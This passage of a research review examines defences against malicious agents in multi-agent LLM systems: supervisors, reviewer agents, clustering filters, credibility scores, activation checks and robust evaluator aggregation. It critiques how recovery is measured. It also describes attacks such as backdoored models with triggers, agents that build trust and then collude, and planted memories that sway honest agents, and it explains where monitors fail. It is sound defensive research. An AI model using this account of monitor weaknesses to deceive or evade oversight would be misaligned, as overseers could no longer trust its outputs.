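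Yang and colleagues also tested the defences only on easy cases: the steered model, which fails almost everything, and the inverted-reward model. The reward model they used as a supervisor was the same one whose scores they had inverted to train the inverted-reward model, so it was bound to be good at spotting that model. The Qwen judge did at least as well without this advantage, which suggests that the bad answers were easy to recognise anyway. They did not test the defences on the fine-tuned models, whose plausible mistakes would be much harder to catch.

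### Recovery compared with what?

A defence can raise a system's score without undoing any of the attacker's damage. The clearest example is the feedback system on HumanEval, which had 140 programming problems:

- the honest pool solved 90 (0.643)
- with the steered model added, the system solved 79 (0.564)
- with the steered model and the Qwen judge, it solved 123 (0.879)

With a supervisor, the attacked system achieved 137% of the honest system's score. It solved 33 problems that the honest system never solved. Solving these can't count as recovering from the attack, so the supervisor must have improved the system in some other way.

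Chance doesn't explain a gain this large. The standard error of a score p on n problems is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

or about 0.041 for the honest system and 0.028 for the supervised one. Treating the two results as independent, the difference of 0.236 has a standard error of 0.049, so it is almost five times as large as its standard error. The drop that the attack caused, from 90 problems to 79, is only 1.4 times its standard error. On this test, the attack may have done no harm at all.

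A single unaltered Qwen model scored 0.936 on the same test, well above the honest feedback system and also above the supervised one. The feedback itself therefore seems to have spoiled many good programs, and disabling the weakest participants may have helped simply by reducing the amount of bad advice.

The experiment needed one more condition, an honest pool with the same supervisor. Let B be the honest pool's score and A the score after the attack. Let H and D be the same two scores with the supervisor switched on. The attack costs

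B − A without the supervisor, and H − D with it

The published recovery rate, D / B, combines the supervisor's protection with its general effect on quality. In the HumanEval example, the supervisor would have blocked the attack completely if H were 0.88, but if H were 0.93, the attack would still be lowering the score by five points, and a recovery rate of 137% would not show that loss. Yang and colleagues do not report H for any system. The problem is widespread, because 76 of their 120 defended scores are higher than the honest pool's.

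The feedback system with the Qwen judge scored 0.879 on HumanEval whichever of the two malicious models was present. If the judge excluded the malicious model both times, only the supervised honest pool remained, so H is probably close to 0.88.

The missing control may also make a defence look worse than it is. On CocoNot, the graph-based router scored 0.613 with honest models. It scored between 0.460 and 0.495 with every combination of the three defences and two malicious models. These similar results suggest that a defended router would score about 0.48 on this test even without an attack. If so, the remaining loss comes from the defences rather than from the attack.

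### Adding a reviewer

Huang and colleagues tested two ways of correcting errors without removing any agents. The Challenger changes every agent's instructions to tell it to question the work it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts each message and corrects any errors it finds before passing the message on. For example, when a corrupted coder sends a faulty program to the tester, the Inspector can repair it on the way.

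These are the scores on HumanEval for Self-collaboration, a linear system, running on GPT-3.5.

| Attack on the coder | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Rewritten instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Altered messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

In the first row, the control with no attack, the two defences together raised the score by only 0.6 points, or one problem out of 164, so nearly all of the improvement under attack comes from protection against the attack. Rewriting the coder's instructions lowered the score by 32.9 points without the defences and by 1.8 points with them.

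The paper's figure of "up to 96.4%" is a share of the loss:

(75.0 − 43.3) / (76.2 − 43.3) = 96.4%

It is therefore stricter than the recovery rate in *Among Us*, which would put this system at 57% of its original score with no defence and 98% with both defences.

An Inspector that can rewrite a program is in effect a second coder, which gives a linear system redundancy it otherwise lacks. This probably explains much of the Inspector's success, but it also means that the Inspector must be able to write the program itself. The researchers tested the defences on only two systems and one kind of task, and they draw no firm conclusion about which defence suits which attack.

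A system can also combine reviewers with exclusion. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) describes a system that corrects messages, then excludes the agents it has identified as malicious from the final vote. Exclusion matters because malicious agents can tip a close vote even if they have persuaded no other agents.

### Dropping the answer that stands apart

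In a layered system, the aggregator can compare the answers it receives and discard the odd one out. Wolf and colleagues call their simplest version of this Cluster & Filter:

1. Collect the three answers from the second layer.
2. Convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Divide the embeddings into two clusters of similar answers.
4. Discard the smaller cluster and give the rest to the aggregator.

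They also tried three variations. Cluster & Prompt keeps all the answers but tells the aggregator which cluster each belongs to. Dropout & Vote runs the aggregator on every subset of the answers and takes a majority vote. Dropout & Cluster runs the aggregator on the same subsets, clusters the results, and has the aggregator write a final answer from the larger cluster.

The researchers tested all four on their most damaging case, in which a passage was split between the models and one opposer misled a Mixtral aggregator about it. Without the opposer, the system scored 92%.

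| Defence | Accuracy | Aggregator calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 1 |
| Cluster & Prompt | 55% | 1 |
| Dropout & Vote | 61% | 7 |
| Dropout & Cluster | 80% | 8 |
| Cluster & Filter | 82% | 1 |

Among the methods that discard answers, the one that needs the least computation also worked best. Dropout & Vote has a structural weakness. Three answers form seven non-empty subsets, and each answer appears in four of them. If the aggregator adopts the deceptive model's wrong answer whenever a subset includes it, that answer wins by four votes to three.

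We can roughly estimate from the 82% accuracy how often Cluster & Filter removed the deceiver. With the deceiver removed by hand, this aggregator had scored 89% or 96%, depending on the run. If accuracy stays near 44% whenever the filter misses the deceiver, the filter must have removed it on about 70% to 85% of the questions. Removing one of the three answers at random would exclude the deceiver a third of the time.

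"Recovery" is ambiguous here too. The defence raised the score from 44% to 82%. The new score is 89% of the original, and the increase made up 79% of the loss. Wolf and colleagues report a recovery rate of 72% because they count the share of the undefended system's wrong answers that the defence corrected.

On AlpacaEval, the open-ended test, Cluster & Filter raised the attacked system's win rate from 37.9% to 50.2%, slightly above the honest system's 49.2%, a difference well within chance. The published results for the defences again do not include a test of the filter on an honest system. That control would be especially useful here because splitting three answers into two clusters always leaves one answer by itself, so the filter discards an answer even when all three models are honest. This loss matters most if each model has read a different part of a passage. The researchers describe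 their defences as partial mitigation and note that Cluster & Filter depends on how accurately the embeddings separate the answers.

### Judging a model by its record

Clustering starts afresh with each question. Credibility scoring carries information forward, so that a model that has often misled the group loses influence. In the system that Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, propose, every model starts with the same score, for example 0.5. After each question, the system computes two numbers. The reward r, between −1 and 1, measures how good the group's final answer was. The contribution c measures how much a particular model influenced that answer. The model's credibility then changes to

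new score = old score × (1 + η × c × r)

where η sets the speed of learning. Suppose η is 0.5 and the group gives a wrong answer, so r is −1. A malicious model responsible for 60% of the result drops from 0.5 to 0.35, while an honest model responsible for 10% drops only to 0.475. On the next question, a coordinating model reads all the answers along with the scores and gives more weight to credible sources.

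When the models don't communicate, the system can calculate each model's c by comparing the results with and without that model's answer. In a discussion, a judge (here GPT-4o mini) reads the transcript and divides responsibility among the models.

The main experiments used five small models, three of them malicious. On grade-school maths, credibility scores raised accuracy from 23% to 43% for a chain of Llama-3.2-3B models and from 65% to 75.5% for randomly connected Qwen2.5-7B models. Most of the other combinations also improved. On a set of maths and statistics questions, accuracy with the scores stayed near 31% with one to four malicious models, while coordination without them never exceeded 24%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so neither method was much use on those questions.

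A simple majority vote did better than credibility scoring on grade-school maths, even though most of the voters were malicious. According to Ebrahimi and colleagues, the malicious models occasionally switched to the right answer during the discussion, perhaps because an honest model had persuaded them. The researchers acknowledge that models trained to deceive might be less cooperative.

Credibility scoring depends even more on its judge. When Llama-3.2-3B replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge, the accuracy of the Qwen models fell by 54%. But GPT-4o mini judged code poorly. On 50 HumanEval problems, the defended system scored 16% or 12%, depending on how the models were connected, while a single Llama model had scored 32% before any discussion. A better judge would help, but Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that giving the task directly to that judge might then be more effective.

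A good record can also be misleading. Suppose three malicious models have each earned a weight of 0.9, and seven honest ones have 0.35 each. If the malicious models then agree on a wrong answer, they outweigh the honest ones by 2.7 to 2.45. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) addresses this by combining each model's record with a check of its current answer. A small language model with 1.5 billion parameters estimates whether the answer is right, and a second detector checks for signs of manipulation. *MiniRep* also limits the total influence of models that share the same underlying model, so that several copies don't count as independent votes. It then selects seven of ten models and weights their answers to reach a decision.

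The researchers tested every method with and without an attack. On competition maths problems, *MiniRep* scored 66.75% without an attack and 61.95% on average under attack, while the best of the other methods scored 59.25% and 54.37%. *MiniRep*'s lead was therefore almost the same without an attack (7.5 points) as with one (7.6 points). It combines answers better than the other methods, but the attacks lowered its score by nearly as much as they lowered theirs.

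Against malicious models that first build up a good record, *MiniRep* beat the best alternative in five of eight programming tests, tied in two and lost one. It won by one to three problems out of 100, and the researchers don't claim that the differences are statistically significant. The tests used saved first answers without any debate, so the malicious models couldn't try to persuade the honest ones.

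Records also help when agents can choose whom to work with. *AEP* (2026) tested agents that behave normally until another agent contacts them, then return corrupted results that look harmless. With 40% of the agents malicious, the normalised drop in task score was 0.035 under the paper's own system, against 0.350 and 1.000 under two other systems that used a small safety filter. The filter checked messages but did not reduce later contact with the malicious agents. Under the paper's system, that contact eventually fell to zero.

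### Looking inside the model

Instead of judging the text, a defender can examine the activations that produced it. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, start by recording a model's final-layer activations during normal work and averaging them into a reference vector μ. For each new response with activation h, they compute

δ = 1 − cos(h, μ)

which is near zero when h points in almost the same direction as μ. If δ exceeds a threshold, the system treats the agent as compromised. It then pushes the activation back towards μ, the reverse of the steering that other researchers used to make models malicious, and lets the agent continue.

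The method achieved an F1 score of 0.94 when agents worked in rounds and 0.93 when they worked at their own pace. Methods that analyse the pattern of messages scored 0.72 and 0.38 respectively. F1 combines the share of malicious agents that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

A detector's F1 score depends on how common malicious agents are. A detector that catches 90% of malicious models and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones has an F1 score of 0.91 if 40% of the models are malicious. If only 1% are malicious, the score drops to 0.26, because the detector flags about 50 honest models and nine malicious ones in every thousand. Test groups often contain a large share of malicious agents, up to 40% in Xu and colleagues' tests. An operator who buys models from reputable companies should expect far fewer, so most of that operator's alarms would be false.

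Activation-based detection also needs access to the model's internals, which rules out models behind an ordinary API. It needs examples of normal behaviour too, which are easy to collect if the agent was honest before someone attacked it through a prompt or its memory. If the model was already malicious when it joined the system, there is no earlier honest behaviour to record, and the best available reference would be a trusted model of the same type.

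### When the signals fail

A backdoored model answers normally until its trigger appears, so it earns a good record and gives its peers no reason to suspect it. Only a check on its answer to a question that contains the trigger can catch it, and only if the checker recognises the answer as harmful. It therefore matters whether a supervisor scores the models on every question or just once, and *Among Us* does not make clear which it does.

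Majority-based defences fail when most of the answers are malicious. If two of three models give the same wrong answer, Cluster & Filter removes the honest one. Attackers can also start in the minority and gain a majority by persuading honest models. *PropGuard* (2026) describes eight agents discussing whether light fixtures are a fixed asset. All five honest agents correctly said at first that they are. The other three had false claims planted in their memories, and they persuaded most of the honest agents. A vote after that discussion would have made the agents that were still right look suspicious. *Among Us* avoids this problem by holding its vote before the models collaborate.

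Even in a pool with no malicious models, the minority is sometimes right. In the earlier vote among five honest models, the right answers are in the minority on 16% of questions. A good aggregator might recognise a correct answer that only two models gave, but not if a filter has already deleted it. Excluding the dissenters from later questions would be worse, because a model that is often right when all the others are wrong is the most useful one in the pool.

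A supervisor that is less capable than the models in the pool may rate a fluent wrong answer above a correct one that it can't follow. This matters less when an answer is easier to check than to produce, as with a program that the supervisor can run. A compromised supervisor is more dangerous than any ordinary member of the pool, because it can exclude the honest models and keep the malicious one.

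One response is to use several supervisors. In DecentLLMs, which Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describes, worker models answer a question independently and a separate group of evaluators scores every answer. Each evaluator gives five marks from 0 to 20, for qualities such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. The system then combines the evaluators' marks for an answer by finding their geometric median, the point z that minimises

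Σ‖z − Aₖ‖

where Aₖ is the list of five marks from evaluator k. An extreme score pulls this point much less than it pulls an average. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

In one example, eight honest evaluators faced a growing number of malicious ones, which gave full marks to a malicious worker and zero to everyone else. DecentLLMs kept choosing an honest worker's answer with up to six malicious evaluators and failed with seven. A plain average would have done almost as well. The eight honest evaluators gave the best honest answer a total of 710 marks and the malicious one 181, so with k malicious evaluators the malicious answer wins once

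181 + 100k > 710

which first happens at k = 6. The geometric median therefore tolerated just one more malicious evaluator than an average would have. The malicious answers were also easy to mark down, because they contained advertisements and altered numbers.

DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 difficult exam questions correctly, against 64 and 50 for two voting methods in which a leader proposes an answer. Jo did not run those methods in full but assumed that the leader proposes an answer about a third of the way or halfway down the evaluators' ranking, so the comparison mainly shows that the top-ranked answer is better than lower-ranked ones. The evaluators also made mistakes. In the paper's example, a wrong answer received a combined score of 83.0 and a correct one 55.6. Jo leaves more reliable scoring to future work.

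### The cost of checking and excluding

Defences that read every answer need extra computation on every question. The table gives approximate figures for the set-ups described above.

| Defence | Extra work per question |
|---|---|
| Vote among six models | Up to six calls, one for each voter |
| Supervisor for a six-model router | Five more answers, plus a score for each of the six |
| Cluster & Filter | Three embeddings |
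| Dropout & Vote | Six more aggregator calls |
| Credibility scoring | Two judge calls |
| DecentLLMs | Nine evaluator calls |
| Inspector | One call for each message |
| Activation check | No extra model calls |

The extra computation needed for supervision matters most in systems that use a router. Operators use a router so that only one model has to answer each question, but a supervisor needs a first answer from every model to compare them. Supervising every question therefore removes most of the savings. Checking the models once in advance takes much less computation but misses malicious behavior that appears only in response to a trigger. A compromise is to supervise only the questions on which a wrong answer would do serious harm.

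Strong judges can also be too expensive to test properly. Ebrahimi and colleagues say that repeated calls limited their experiments with models such as GPT-4o. In DecentLLMs, agents took about 221 seconds to agree on one question, although this time stayed roughly constant as the number of malicious agents rose.

Excluding a model can also stop the whole task, because it may be the only agent that can use a particular tool. Xu and colleagues give this as a reason for correcting agents instead. Their systems completed 97% of tasks, compared with 83% for defences that isolate suspects. Correction makes more sense for an honest agent that someone has misled than for a model whose own weights are malicious. The operator would have to keep correcting the malicious model indefinitely and would be better off replacing it.
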